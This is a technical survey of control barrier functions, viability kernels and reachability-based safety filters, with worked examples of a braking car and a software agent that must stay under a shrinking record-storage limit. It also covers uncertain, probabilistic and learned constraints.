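For the car, take h = b − x − v²/(2a) when it moves forward, which is the road that would be left after an emergency stop, and h = b − x otherwise. While the car moves forward, the inequality becomes

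u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s² and 50 metres of road, h is 10 metres. With γ = 1 per second the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and with γ = 2 it may still coast. At h = 0 it must brake fully whatever γ is. A larger γ lets the driver wait longer before braking, but the car must then brake harder.

A safety filter built on h changes the proposed action as little as possible. It solves

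minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(s) · f(s, u) ≥ −γh(s)

If the driver asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s² and γ is 1, the filter returns −2.5 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) explains that the constraint is linear in u whenever the control enters the dynamics linearly. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a small onboard computer can solve in real time.

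This depends on choosing h well. The obvious choice, the distance b − x, changes at rate −v whatever the driver does, so u drops out of the inequality and only v ≤ γ(b − x) remains. With γ = 1, a car at 20 m/s passes this test until it is 20 metres from the wall, although it needed 40 metres to stop. Tonkens and Herbert call a function with the right sign inside and outside its set a *candidate* CBF. It is valid only if some control within the real limits satisfies the inequality at every point in C, and C lies inside the kernel.

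### The safety value function

The *safety value function* provides an h without guesswork, at the cost of computing the kernel. Let l(s) be the constraint margin, which is non-negative exactly on K. Then

V(s) = max over u of min over t ≥ 0 of l(φ(t, s, u))

is the worst margin ahead under the best control, and the kernel is the set where V(s) ≥ 0. For the car with l = b − x, the best control is full braking and the worst margin comes when the car stops, so V is the h above.

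For a system that moves in steps, V satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) }

The worst margin ahead is the smaller of today's margin and the worst margin from the best next state. Starting with V₀ = l and applying the equation's right side n times gives a non-negative value at exactly the states in the removal procedure's set Kₙ. Iterating the equation therefore removes the same states as the procedure, but also gives each state's margin. With a disturbance d, the maximum over u becomes a maximum over u of a minimum over d, and the states with non-negative values form the discriminating kernel.

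Learning programs estimate V from sampled transitions. They start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly, which works reliably if every application brings different guesses closer together. The safety equation doesn't do this. If an agent can only wait and its margin stays at 10 records, the equation reads V = min{10, V}, and every number up to 10 solves it. Fisac and others dealt with this in 2019 by adding a discount factor, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. With a factor β between 0 and 1, the equation becomes

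V(s) = (1 − β) l(s) + β min{ l(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) }

The only solution for the waiting agent is now 10. The discount also changes the answer for other agents. The record-holding agent that starts with 75 records has margins of 25, 15, 5 and −5 as it deletes at the full rate, so its true value at step 0 is −5. With β = 0.9 the discounted value is +0.61, which wrongly puts the agent in the kernel. With β = 0.95 it is −2.1. The discount can only raise the value, because it mixes in l(s), which is never below the true value.

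Other discounts preserve the kernel but lose the size of the margin inside it. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares several forms of discounting, including one that multiplies the margin l by e^(−γt). The value keeps the correct sign, but if l is bounded, the value is zero throughout the kernel because any positive margin shrinks to zero as t grows.

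For problems with a deadline, *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the discount. The method works backwards through time slices. Within a slice, the value at a state is a weighted mix of the value already found for the next slice and the unknown value at a nearby state in the same slice, capped at l. Because the unknown value has a weight below one, each slice has a single solution. The paper proves that these solutions converge to the true V as the steps shrink.

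They then trained neural networks using this scheme. In simulation, 0.24% of the states that the network classified as safe for a 13-dimensional quadrotor led to failure under the network's own controller, as did 3.04% for a 40-dimensional test system. A rival method reached 0.25% on the 40-dimensional system, but its boundary had the wrong number of pieces on 72 of 100 two-dimensional slices, compared with 27 for the new method. A learned value can be right almost everywhere by volume and still misplace the boundary, where a filter has to act.

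### Why the barrier's region lies inside the kernel

Suppose h is a valid CBF under the real control limits U, and its region C lies inside K. Then C lies inside Viab(K). For a system that moves in steps, the CBF condition is that some u gives

h(f(s, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(s), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

From any state in C, the agent can choose such a u and reach a state where h is again non-negative. It can repeat this forever without leaving C. Because C is inside K, the starting state is in the kernel.

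In continuous time, the inequality at h = 0 means that some available velocity doesn't reduce h. If the gradient of h is non-zero there, this velocity points into C or along its boundary, which is Nagumo's tangency condition. Under the assumptions of the viability theorem, at least one evolution from every state of C therefore stays in C forever. In *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out that some control can keep the state in C, and that the kernel is the largest subset of K with this property.

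The step of the proof that chooses u from U is valid only if U reflects the real limits. If an engineer assumes braking of 8 m/s² but the tyres deliver only 5, the formula gives a stopping distance of 25 metres at 20 m/s. A car 30 metres from the wall has h = 5 and looks safe, but it needs 40 metres to stop.

If h is non-negative at a state, the agent can stay within the constraints from there. A negative h doesn't show that the state is lost, because the kernel can include states where h is negative. Showing that a state is lost requires V or a proven outer approximation of the kernel.

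Choi and colleagues also show that the two regions coincide if V is differentiable throughout the kernel, as with the car. Wherever V has a gradient, some control keeps V from falling, which is more than the CBF inequality requires, so V is itself a CBF and C is the whole kernel. A second wall behind the car gives the kernel a corner, at the state where the car touches the rear wall and moves away at the highest speed from which it can still stop. If a CBF has a non-zero gradient along the boundary of C, that boundary is smooth, so C must leave out a small part of the kernel near the corner. For systems that move in steps, V is always a valid barrier, because their condition contains no derivatives and the Bellman equation implies max V(f(s, u)) ≥ V(s).

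Using V directly as a filter can forbid a car with plenty of road from approaching the wall at all, because V's optimal control never lets the worst margin shrink. A common remedy is to intervene only when V is almost zero, but this makes the vehicle jerk. Choi and colleagues instead multiply the future margin by e^(γt) before taking the minimum. This doesn't change the sign, so over a finite horizon the function still marks the exact kernel, but a filter based on it lets the margin shrink at rate γ. They later found that over an infinite horizon the function can become unbounded or discontinuous, and its equation can have several solutions.

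### When a safe set must have a barrier function

In *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, Mestres and Cortés (2024) study the converse question of whether every set in which a controller can keep the system has a CBF. They call a closed set safe if some locally Lipschitz controller (one whose output doesn't change too sharply between neighbouring states) keeps the system in it.

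For closed and bounded safe sets, it was already known that if the set is the region h ≥ 0 of a continuously differentiable h whose gradient isn't zero on the boundary, then h is a CBF. The safe controller never lets h fall at the boundary. Further inside, h can fall only at a bounded rate because the set is bounded, so a sufficiently large α satisfies the CBF inequality.

Unbounded sets are harder. Mestres and Cortés give the system

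x′ = xy + 1, y′ = −y + u

with the constraint x ≥ 0. At x = 0 the state moves inward at speed 1 whatever the control, so the set is safe. But h = x isn't a CBF. At x = 1, say, h changes at rate y + 1, which has no lower bound as y goes to minus infinity, and α(1) is a single number. The function h = xe^y describes the same set and works, because with u = 0 it grows at rate e^y.

They prove that a safe set has a CBF if, for example, the dynamics, the safe controller and the set's defining function are all polynomials. It also has one if a safe controller keeps every trajectory that starts inside at a positive margin from the edge. To prove the second result, they take the smallest future margin under that controller, which is a safety value function for a fixed policy, and smooth it into an infinitely differentiable function. With a more general α, every safe set has a CBF.

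These theorems don't show that every viability kernel has a CBF. The standard definition requires C to have an interior, but for x′ = x on the interval from −1 to 1, the kernel is the single point 0, which has no interior. A CBF also doesn't guarantee a continuous controller. In another of their examples, the permitted controls form two separate regions, and any controller that satisfies the inequality has to jump from one to the other.

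Two valid CBFs can also fail when combined. Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, consider a vehicle that moves in a plane, can accelerate at up to 1 along each axis, and heads into the corner between two walls. In one instance of their example, it is 0.25 from the corner with a speed of 1 and needs 0.5 to stop. Each wall's CBF is zero there, because the vehicle could avoid that wall alone by braking and swerving towards the other one, but no acceleration avoids both. They design each function for a smaller set of controls than the vehicle has, to leave room in the full set for satisfying both functions at once, and then remove any states where conflicts remain. An agent with separate filters for its budget, storage and permissions also needs a check that all three can be satisfied together.

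### Refining a rough barrier function

Engineers usually write h by hand, so it is often too cautious in some places and wrong in others. Tonkens and Herbert start the Bellman iteration from such a candidate h instead of from the margin l. If the iteration converges, the result solves the Bellman equation, and from any state in its non-negative region some control can keep the system inside K. This region may be smaller than the kernel because the equation can have several solutions, but in all their simulations it was the kernel or a close inner approximation.

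If the candidate's region already lies inside the kernel, the filter can use every intermediate result. Each round adds only states from which the system can reach a safe region without breaking a constraint, and those states are also in the kernel. In the cruise-control simulation, a car with a target speed of 24 m/s follows a slower one. The candidate leaves out air and rolling resistance, which help the car brake, so it is safe but cautious. After refinement, the car held its speed for longer. Using an unfinished iteration was safe when it started from h but not when it started from l.

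Tonkens and Herbert also claim that an invalid candidate never becomes less safe from one round to the next, but this is not true in general. Suppose a trolley without brakes rolls at 1 m/s towards a wall at 10 metres, so it will hit the wall from every position, and the candidate wrongly marks the positions between 4 and 6 metres as safe. After two seconds' worth of iteration, the function marks the positions between 2 and 4 metres as safe, because from there the trolley reaches positions that the candidate marked as safe. Those positions were in neither the kernel nor the candidate's safe region. An engineer can prevent this by keeping only states that the previous round also marked as safe, but then the region can only shrink.

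Their method works on a grid, so they consider models with at most about six dimensions. In one test, they refined a hand-made barrier function for a simulated quadrotor modeled in four dimensions. The original function let the quadrotor crash on some tasks and kept it from reaching safe goals on others. The refined version did neither.

Refinement is also a way to respond to drift. If the constraint loosens, an iteration that starts from the old V only adds states, and each intermediate region is safe. If the constraint tightens, the iteration only removes states. It ends at the new kernel under the usual conditions, but its region may contain lost states until it finishes.

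### Barrier functions that change with time

When the constraint moves, h depends on time as well, and the condition gains a term for the movement of the constraint:

∂h/∂t + ∇h · f(s, u) ≥ −α(h)

At h = 0, this is the boundary inequality for moving sets, except that it must hold for a chosen control rather than for every possible velocity. The extra term accounts for how fast the limit is moving now but not for where it will be later. For example, suppose the record-holding agent starts with 80 records and its filter uses h = L_t − n with γ = 1, the most permissive setting, which requires only that h be non-negative after the next step.

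| Step | Limit | Records held if the agent always deletes 10 | L_t − n | Valid barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | −10 |
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | −10 | −10 |

The filter finds a permissible action at steps 0 and 1. At step 2 no action satisfies the condition, and the quadratic program or its equivalent has no solution. The last column shows

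h(t, n) = min over k ≥ 0 of (L_(t+k) + 10k) − n

which is the safety value function of the moving problem. It gives −10 from the start.

For an agent that starts with 65 records, this h is 5. If the agent proposes to delete nothing, which would lower h to −5 at the next step, the filter changes the proposal to deleting 5 records. With γ = 0.5, the filter would require h to be at least 2.5, and the agent would have to delete 8.

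At run time the filter does only one subtraction and one comparison, because someone has already done the look-ahead by working backwards through the schedule and storing the numbers 70, 60, 50 and 40. These numbers are valid only for that schedule. If the regulator lowers the final limit to 30, the old filter will still pass an agent with 65 records, even though the agent can no longer comply.

Computing h afresh for every schedule is expensive. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2024), in *From Time-Invariant to Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, reuse a fixed barrier b(s) by adding a function of time:

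h(t, s) = b(s) + λ(t), with λ(t) between 0 and Λ

They require b to satisfy the CBF inequality on the larger region b ≥ −Λ, so that the system can still move back towards C from outside it. They also limit how fast λ may fall, which they interpret as requiring that the barrier not shift faster than the state can move inward. When α is linear, some control gives ∇b · f ≥ −γb and the schedule satisfies λ′ ≥ −γλ. Adding these two inequalities gives the CBF inequality for h, which completes the proof.

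In the continuous-time version of the record-holding example, the agent can delete up to 10 records an hour, and the limit falls steadily from 100 to 40 over three hours. With b = 40 − n and a linear α, a positive λ can only decay exponentially, so it never reaches zero. But the limit is exactly 40 after three hours, so λ has to be zero throughout and the filter accepts at most 40 records. Wiltz and Dimarogonas also allow suitable curved functions for α. If α stays near 10 until λ is almost zero, λ can start just below 30 and the filter accepts almost 70 records, which is nearly the whole kernel and almost 30 more than with a linear α. Adding λ(t) also shifts the whole boundary by the same amount in b, so a constraint that changes shape needs either a new b or a conservative approximation.

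For moving bodies, h is often the distance between them. This distance isn't differentiable for bodies with flat faces, since two parallel faces have many pairs of nearest points. Usevitch and Sahleen solve this by wrapping each body in a slightly larger one with rounded edges, using a smooth substitute for the maximum of the inequalities that define the faces. While the enlarged bodies are apart, the nearest points are unique and the squared distance has a gradient with respect to each body's position and shape. The enlargement can be as small as the engineer likes. As with any candidate h, the engineer must still check that some control within the limits satisfies the resulting inequality.

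### Returning to safety by a deadline

A barrier function can also make a system reach a target by a deadline. *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu, 2022) sets h to the time left minus the travel time to the target at top speed. If the system can move at that speed in any direction and there are no obstacles, h is non-negative exactly when the target is still reachable by the deadline, so the region where h ≥ 0 is the target's capture basin. For the auditor who accepts at most 30 records at step 3, h = (3 − t) − (n − 30)/10, which allows at most 60 records at step 0, as before. The agent may add records for a while, provided h stays non-negative.

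After a breach h is negative, and the ordinary condition with α(h) = γh makes it rise towards zero without ever guaranteeing arrival. Replacing γh with a suitable power of h guarantees a return within a computable time, but often well before the deadline and with more effort than necessary. Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, fix the time of return itself. They choose a function r(t) that rises from the present value of h to zero at the deadline t₁, and require

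∇h · f(s, u) − r′(t) + α(h − r(t)) ≥ 0

This keeps h at or above r, so the system is back within the constraint by t₁. If the controller holds the expression at exactly zero, the gap e = h − r obeys e′ = −α(e). The gap starts at zero, so it stays at zero and the system returns exactly at t₁. The engineer can then choose the shape of r to save effort.

In a cruise-control simulation, a car starts 20 metres behind another at 20 m/s, too close for its required gap of 1.8 seconds, and has 15 seconds to recover. The new method used about 25% less control effort than one earlier method and about 65% less than another, because it took all the available time while the other two restored the gap early. In simulated roundabouts, it used the least energy under balanced, unbalanced and heavy traffic. Under balanced traffic, the average car spent 0.16 time steps without a conflict-free merging order,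 compared with 0.23 for the best earlier method. In heavy traffic, both methods averaged 0.21.

The theorem assumes that some control within the limits can follow r. An agent with 60 records and a settled limit of 40 can return in four hours by deleting 5 an hour, or in two hours by deleting 10 an hour. It cannot meet a one-hour deadline, because deleting 20 an hour exceeds its control limits. The shortest feasible deadline is the minimum return time, which comes from a reachability calculation because the barrier inequality does not provide it. The method saves effort by letting the breach last as long as the deadline allows, whereas the minimal time of crisis approach minimises the time spent in breach.

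A system that returns to h = 0 stays within the constraint only if h is a valid barrier. In the cruise-control example, h is the gap minus 1.8 times the speed. With braking limited to 4 m/s², as in the roundabout simulations, a car that reaches h = 0 while going more than 7.2 m/s faster than the car ahead will immediately breach the constraint again.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Needs | Guarantees | Cost | When the constraint changes |
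|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact safety value function | Dynamics, control limits and constraint | Identifies every state able to stay, and every lost one | Heavy computation beforehand, growing exponentially with dimension on a grid | Needs recomputing, unless the calculation included the change |
| Learned value function | A simulator or sampled transitions | None without a separate check | Long training, cheap use | Needs retraining, or the limit as an input from the start |
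| Valid fixed CBF | An h that satisfies the inequality under the real limits | Its region is inside the kernel | Hard to find, very cheap to use | May pass lost states after a tightening, and is needlessly strict after a loosening |
| Refined CBF | A candidate h, a model and a grid | Valid once the iteration settles | Up to about six dimensions | Can restart from the old function, with safe intermediate results only after a loosening |
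| Fixed CBF plus λ(t) | A b that also works outside its region, and a schedule | Keeps the moving region | Little beyond finding b | Follows uniform shifts that are slow enough |
| Exact-time recovery | A deadline, and a path r that the controls can follow | Return at the deadline, lasting only if h is valid | A small optimisation after each breach | Needs a new r, and possibly a later deadline |

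## Theory for constraints that are uncertain or learned

The barrier values 70, 60, 50 and 40 for the record-holding agent are correct for one schedule of limits, but often nobody can tell the agent the schedule. The operator may know only how large each cut could be, or how likely each cut is, or may have only logs of earlier runs and their breaches.

### Bounds without probabilities

Suppose the storage limit starts at 100 records and falls at each of the next three steps, by at least 20 and at most 30. The agent can still delete 10 records per step. If every cut is 30, the limits are 100, 70, 40 and 10, so the agent can be sure of complying only if it starts with at most

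min(100, 70 + 10, 40 + 20, 10 + 30) = 40

records. With cuts of exactly 20 the answer was 70. Not knowing each cut to within 10 records costs the agent 30 records of capacity.

These starting states belong to the *discriminating kernel*, the set of states from which the agent can keep the constraints against every allowed disturbance. The disturbance here is the size of the cut, and the state has to include the current limit. For a system that moves in steps, the discriminating kernel is the largest subset D of K such that

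for every s in D and every disturbance d, there is a control u with f(s, u, d) in D

An agent outside the ordinary viability kernel is certain to break a constraint, but one that is outside only the discriminating kernel may still comply, without a guarantee. For example, an agent that starts with 50 records fails if all three cuts are 30 but complies if they total 80 or less. The agent can also regain the guarantee. If the first cut is 20, the limit becomes 80 and can fall no lower than 50 after the second cut and 20 after the third. The discriminating kernel at step 1 therefore extends to 40 records, which is what the agent then holds.

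The order of "for every disturbance" and "there is a control" determines whether the agent acts before or after it learns the disturbance. Suppose an agent must keep the only copy of a file on a working server, and at any step one of its two servers may be down. The agent can always place the file safely if it first learns which server is down, but if it must place the file before learning this, neither server is safe for every outage. The states that are safe even when the agent commits first form the *leadership kernel*. This kernel is never larger than the discriminating kernel, which assumes the agent learns the disturbance first (Crück, 2008, *Target problems under state contraints for anisotropic affine dynamics*). *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) draws the same distinction for discrete-time systems.

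In continuous time the two kernels often coincide. Isaacs' condition guarantees this, and it holds whenever the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics as separate added terms, as with a car's brakes and a gust of wind, because neither side's best move then depends on the other's. Software acts in discrete steps, so this guarantee doesn't apply. If a quantity changes by u + d per step, with each between −1 and 1, an agent that sees d before choosing u can cancel it, but an agent that chooses first may be off by 1. The Bellman equation for disturbances takes a maximum over u of a minimum over d, which means the agent commits first, so in discrete time the equation yields the leadership kernel.

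*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2025) lists definitions from the literature that use opposite quantifier orders under similar names. The paper's formula for the discriminating kernel requires that for every disturbance trajectory there be a control trajectory that works. Taken literally, this lets the agent see future disturbances. For example, if moving the file takes a step, only an agent that knows today about tomorrow's outage is safe, but the formula would also count an agent without that knowledge as safe. Game theorists rule this out by requiring *non-anticipative* strategies, under which two disturbance histories that agree up to now must produce the same controls up to now. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead places this requirement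 on the disturbance, which reacts to the control in that paper's formulation.

Discriminating kernels take more computation than ordinary ones, but Crück gives bounds that take less computation to find. A state is inside the kernel if the agent would comply by doing nothing, whatever the disturbance. It is outside if no control keeps the agent compliant against one particular disturbance. For cuts of 20 to 30, doing nothing is enough when the agent starts with 10 records or fewer, and cuts of 20 alone rule out any start above 70. Only states that neither test settles need the full calculation.

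Working backwards through time also requires the range of possible cuts at each step to be independent of earlier cuts. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017), which computes a robust kernel for an epidemic, calls this a strong assumption. Suppose the regulator promises that at most one of the three cuts will exceed 20. The limit then can't end below 30, so the agent can start with up to 60 records. A program that allows a cut of 30 at every step still returns 40. To return 60, its state must also record whether the large cut has already happened.

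### Probabilities and "safe forever"

Preparing for the worst cut every time is wasteful if large cuts are rare. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, fix a confidence level β instead. Their *stochastic viability kernel* contains the states from which some rule for choosing controls satisfies the constraints at every step up to a horizon T with probability at least β. The rule may react to events along the way, and the constraint set K(t, w) may itself depend on the random disturbance w, so the definition covers random drift. The best achievable probability V follows from a backward recursion:

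V(T, x) = P(x ∈ K(T, w))

V(t, x) = max over u of E[ 1{x ∈ K(t, w)} · V(t+1, f(t, x, u, w)) ]

Here 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The kernel at level β is the set where V ≥ β.

Suppose each of the three cuts is independently 20 or 30 with equal probability. An agent that always deletes 10 records complies if its starting number of records is at most 130 minus the sum of the cuts, which gives these probabilities of compliance.

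| Records at step 0 | Probability of meeting every limit |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 100% |
| 41 to 50 | 87.5% |
| 51 to 60 | 50% |
| 61 to 70 | 12.5% |
| More than 70 | 0% |

An operator who accepts 80% confidence can allow 50 records instead of 40, but the recursion assumes that the cuts are independent. If a single decision by the regulator makes all three cuts large or all three small, the chance of a large cut at each step stays the same, but every start from 41 to 70 records succeeds with probability 50%. The kernel at 80% then shrinks back to 40.

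Robust sets can stand in for stochastic ones when the recursion takes too much computation. Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2017), in *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods*, choose a set E of disturbances to guard against. If all N disturbances fall in E with probability at least β, every state that is safe against E belongs to the stochastic set at level β. Their method needs no grid, and they applied it to a spacecraft docking problem. However, it can leave out states that belong to the stochastic set. For the record-holding agent at 80% confidence, E has to include both sizes of cut, since guarding only against cuts of 20 covers one case in eight. The method then returns a limit of 40 records and misses the states from 41 to 50.

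All these probabilities refer to a finite horizon. An agent with a constant risk of 0.1% per step has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The probability of surviving forever is zero for any constant risk above zero.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems under a fixed policy, with a closed and bounded safe set, known continuous dynamics and independent disturbances from one distribution. It proves that some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a *robust invariant set*, which no possible disturbance can push the system out of. If there is no such set, then from every safe state some finite sequence of disturbances drives the system out of the safe set. Because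 the safe set is closed and bounded, there are a number of steps N and a probability p above zero such that, from every safe state, the system leaves within N steps with probability at least p. The probability that it stays safe for k periods of N steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

For the record-holding agent, an empty store is a robust invariant set as long as the agent can refuse new records. An agent that must send an email at every step, with a 0.1% chance each time of including something confidential, has no such set.

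The theorem also splits certification into two steps. Wu and colleagues first compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the range of possible disturbances, which requires no probabilities. They then use sampled disturbances to bound the probability that the system reaches this set in time without leaving the safe set. The result contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, and the samples drawn yield a correct certificate of this with probability at least 1 − δ. Both guarantees depend on knowing the range of disturbances exactly. If a cut of 40 is possible but the operator believes the maximum is 30, more samples cannot correct the invariant set computed in the first step.

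Where no robust invariant set exists, safety can be guaranteed only over a finite horizon. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its safety filter around states from which some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Renewing this guarantee at each step doesn't extend it to a longer horizon. An agent with a constant 0.1% risk of failure per step will meet the requirement of 90% probability of safety over the next 100 steps at every step until it fails. For 99% confidence over 1,000 steps, the risk per step has to be about 0.001%.

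### What failure labels leave out

Sometimes the operator has only logs in which someone has marked the failures, with no range or probability for the constraint. In the example of the six-state computing agent, only the "overdrawn" state would be marked. A classifier trained on these labels would learn the constraint set K, not the viability kernel Viab(K) that the operator needs. It would therefore classify states D and E as safe, although an overdraft is certain from both.

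In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) recover the missing labels by running the removal procedure on logged transitions. They train one classifier per round. A logged transition is a positive example in round k if it involved no violation and ended in a state that the previous round's classifier accepted. On the computing agent's log, this removes E and then D, as before. Wang and Zhang prove that the exact version of this recursion converges to the viability kernel if the initial safe set is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with state and action.

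The learned version can find only what the logged behaviour supports. If nobody in the log ever cancelled a job, the only recorded steps are from B to C, C to D, D to E and E to overdrawn, and the procedure removes all four states, although B and C are in the kernel. Wang and Zhang prove for deterministic systems that the learned set contains any region in which the logged behaviour stayed with at least some minimum probability, provided the classifiers' errors are small compared with that probability. Under the same conditions, the learned set excludes unviable states. They also point out that later rounds can still remove a state that the program wrongly kept, but a wrongly removed state never comes back and may cause its predecessors to be removed too. As a safeguard, the program keeps any logged state that was followed by k safe steps, because that run proves the state was viable for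 k steps.

In reinforcement learning, a penalty can pass information about failure back to earlier decisions without separate labels. *Safe Value Functions* proves that a finite penalty on failure is always enough to make the optimal policy safe from every viable state, with no loss on the original task, and that any larger penalty also works. The smallest sufficient penalty is usually impossible to compute, and it depends on the discount factor, among other things. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a failure that arrives 50 steps after the decision that caused it, a penalty of 1,000 counts for only about 5 when the decision is made, which is too small to outweigh a reward of 10 for that decision. However, very large penalties can impair exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned.

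### How much exploration is enough

Massiani and colleagues prove that an agent learning from fresh experience doesn't need to map every doomed action, meaning every action that leads from a viable state out of the kernel. They start from a *nominal policy*, which the agent would follow if safety were no concern, and a filter that replaces each nominal action with the nearest one that the learned constraint allows. The *critical set* contains the doomed actions that are at least as close to the nominal action as the closest safe action is. A learned constraint that permits the closest safe actions produces the same behaviour as the true kernel if and only if it excludes the critical set. It can wrongly permit any other doomed action, because the filter never picks those.

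In state C, the computing agent can close a job, lock its account or sign an order it can't afford. If its nominal policy is to close a job, the unaffordable order isn't in the critical set, so the agent never has to learn that it is fatal. Greedy exploration suffices for the same reason. An agent that follows its nominal policy wherever the current estimate allows will keep encountering parts of the critical set until it has excluded them all.

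Massiani and colleagues tested this on a toy hovercraft with one state variable and one control. After 20 episodes and 196 samples, the learned policy differed from the best safe one by 2% of the control range on average, although the learned constraint excluded 43% of the safe state-action pairs. The craft failed four times during learning. The theorem does not bound the number of samples or failures, and the critical set can change whenever the nominal policy changes. This matters for agents whose developers update them often. If a new version's nominal policy is to sign large orders, the step from C to D enters the critical set, and the old version may never have tried that step while the constraint was being learned.

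*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) does bound the exposure. It assumes that an agent without a model can't avoid unsafe events while it learns. In the simplest setting, the agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions, some of which sometimes cause damage, and permanently drops an action the first time that action causes damage. It never drops a safe action. If unsafe action a causes damage with probability μ_a, the agent uses it 1/μ_a times on average until damage occurs, so the expected number of unsafe choices is at most the sum of 1/μ_a over the unsafe actions. With ten actions, of which one causes damage 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, the bound is 10 + 100 = 110 unsafe choices. These cause only two damaging events in total, one per unsafe action. If the agent picks uniformly among the remaining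 actions, it finds both unsafe actions in at most about 1,080 rounds on average.

Rare harms therefore take the longest to find, and the agent looks safe until then. Castellano and colleagues extend the approach to systems with states, where damage may follow the decisive action only after a delay, and a longer delay means more exposure. A guarantee of one damaging event per unsafe action is a good result if the damage is an overdraft fee, but it still allows the first leak of a customer list. To prevent that leak, the operator has to supply the constraint without relying on trial and error.

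### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

One alternative is *inverse constraint learning*, which infers a constraint from demonstrations by an expert who already behaves safely. It looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen and didn't. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method recovers the states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube of the failure set. Engineers had generally assumed that it recovers the failure set itself, such as the positions of the trees that a driver avoids. The tube is larger and consists of every state outside the kernel, computed for the expert's dynamics.

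An expert who never fails also never enters a state where failure is inevitable, so avoiding the trees and avoiding these doomed states lead to the same behaviour. Any set of safe demonstrations is therefore consistent with both constraints. The learning method compares the states an unconstrained learner visits with those the expert visits, and marks as forbidden those that only the learner visits. If the expert visits every state outside the tube, the forbidden set is exactly the tube. The theorem assumes this full coverage and a perfect solver.

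Real demonstrations have gaps, so Qadri and colleagues tested the claim on two simulated cars, only one of which could change speed and direction quickly. They used a round obstacle and about 200 start and goal pairs. They computed the true tubes on a three-dimensional grid with 200 points per dimension. The learned constraints resembled these tubes, with errors they attribute to limited coverage. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle, which may explain why earlier work with agile systems had not noticed the difference.

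Because the learned set depends on the expert's dynamics, it may not suit another system. Suppose the expert's car brakes at 5 m/s², so at 20 m/s it never comes within 40 metres of the wall. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 20 metres to stop, but the learned constraint still keeps it 40 metres away at that speed. If the two systems differ enough in ability, the learned constraint may make the task impossible.

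Whether a learned set transfers safely to a weaker system depends on how engineers use it. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop, so it would crash if engineers treated the expert's 40 metres as its kernel. If they instead treat the learned set as a constraint and compute the weaker car's own kernel for it, they exclude no state from which that car can stay safe. Qadri and colleagues describe this transfer as overcautious when the expert is only moderately agile, but that doesn't follow from their assumptions. From any state where the weaker system can stay safe, it can stay out of its own doomed region, which contains the expert's.

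The same mistake is easy to make with software. An experienced purchasing manager may sign orders above the budget because a supplier always lets her cancel them by telephone. An agent that learns from her records will accept the same commitments without being able to phone the supplier to cancel them.

Drift complicates constraint learning further. Suppose a person who knows that the record limit will fall from 100 to 40 demonstrates every safe way of working. She always stays within the moving kernel, which falls from 70 records to 40, so a learner that accounts for the date will infer that kernel rather than the limits. If the regulator then cancels the cuts, the learned constraint keeps its old values, and nothing in it shows the reason for them. A learner that ignores the date will infer a constant limit of 70, which is 30 records too high at step 3. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting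 demonstrations under several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the experts avoid. This would bring the learned set closer to the true constraint, which an engineer could then change by hand.

### When a revision excludes the current state

Any learned or forecast constraint can be revised, and a revision can leave the agent unable to stay within all future limits. Suppose the record-holding agent holds 55 records at step 1 of the original schedule, when the kernel extends to 60. If a new forecast then lowers the final limit from 40 to 30, the kernel shrinks to 50 and the agent is outside it, even though it has followed its filter throughout and every limit so far has matched the original schedule.

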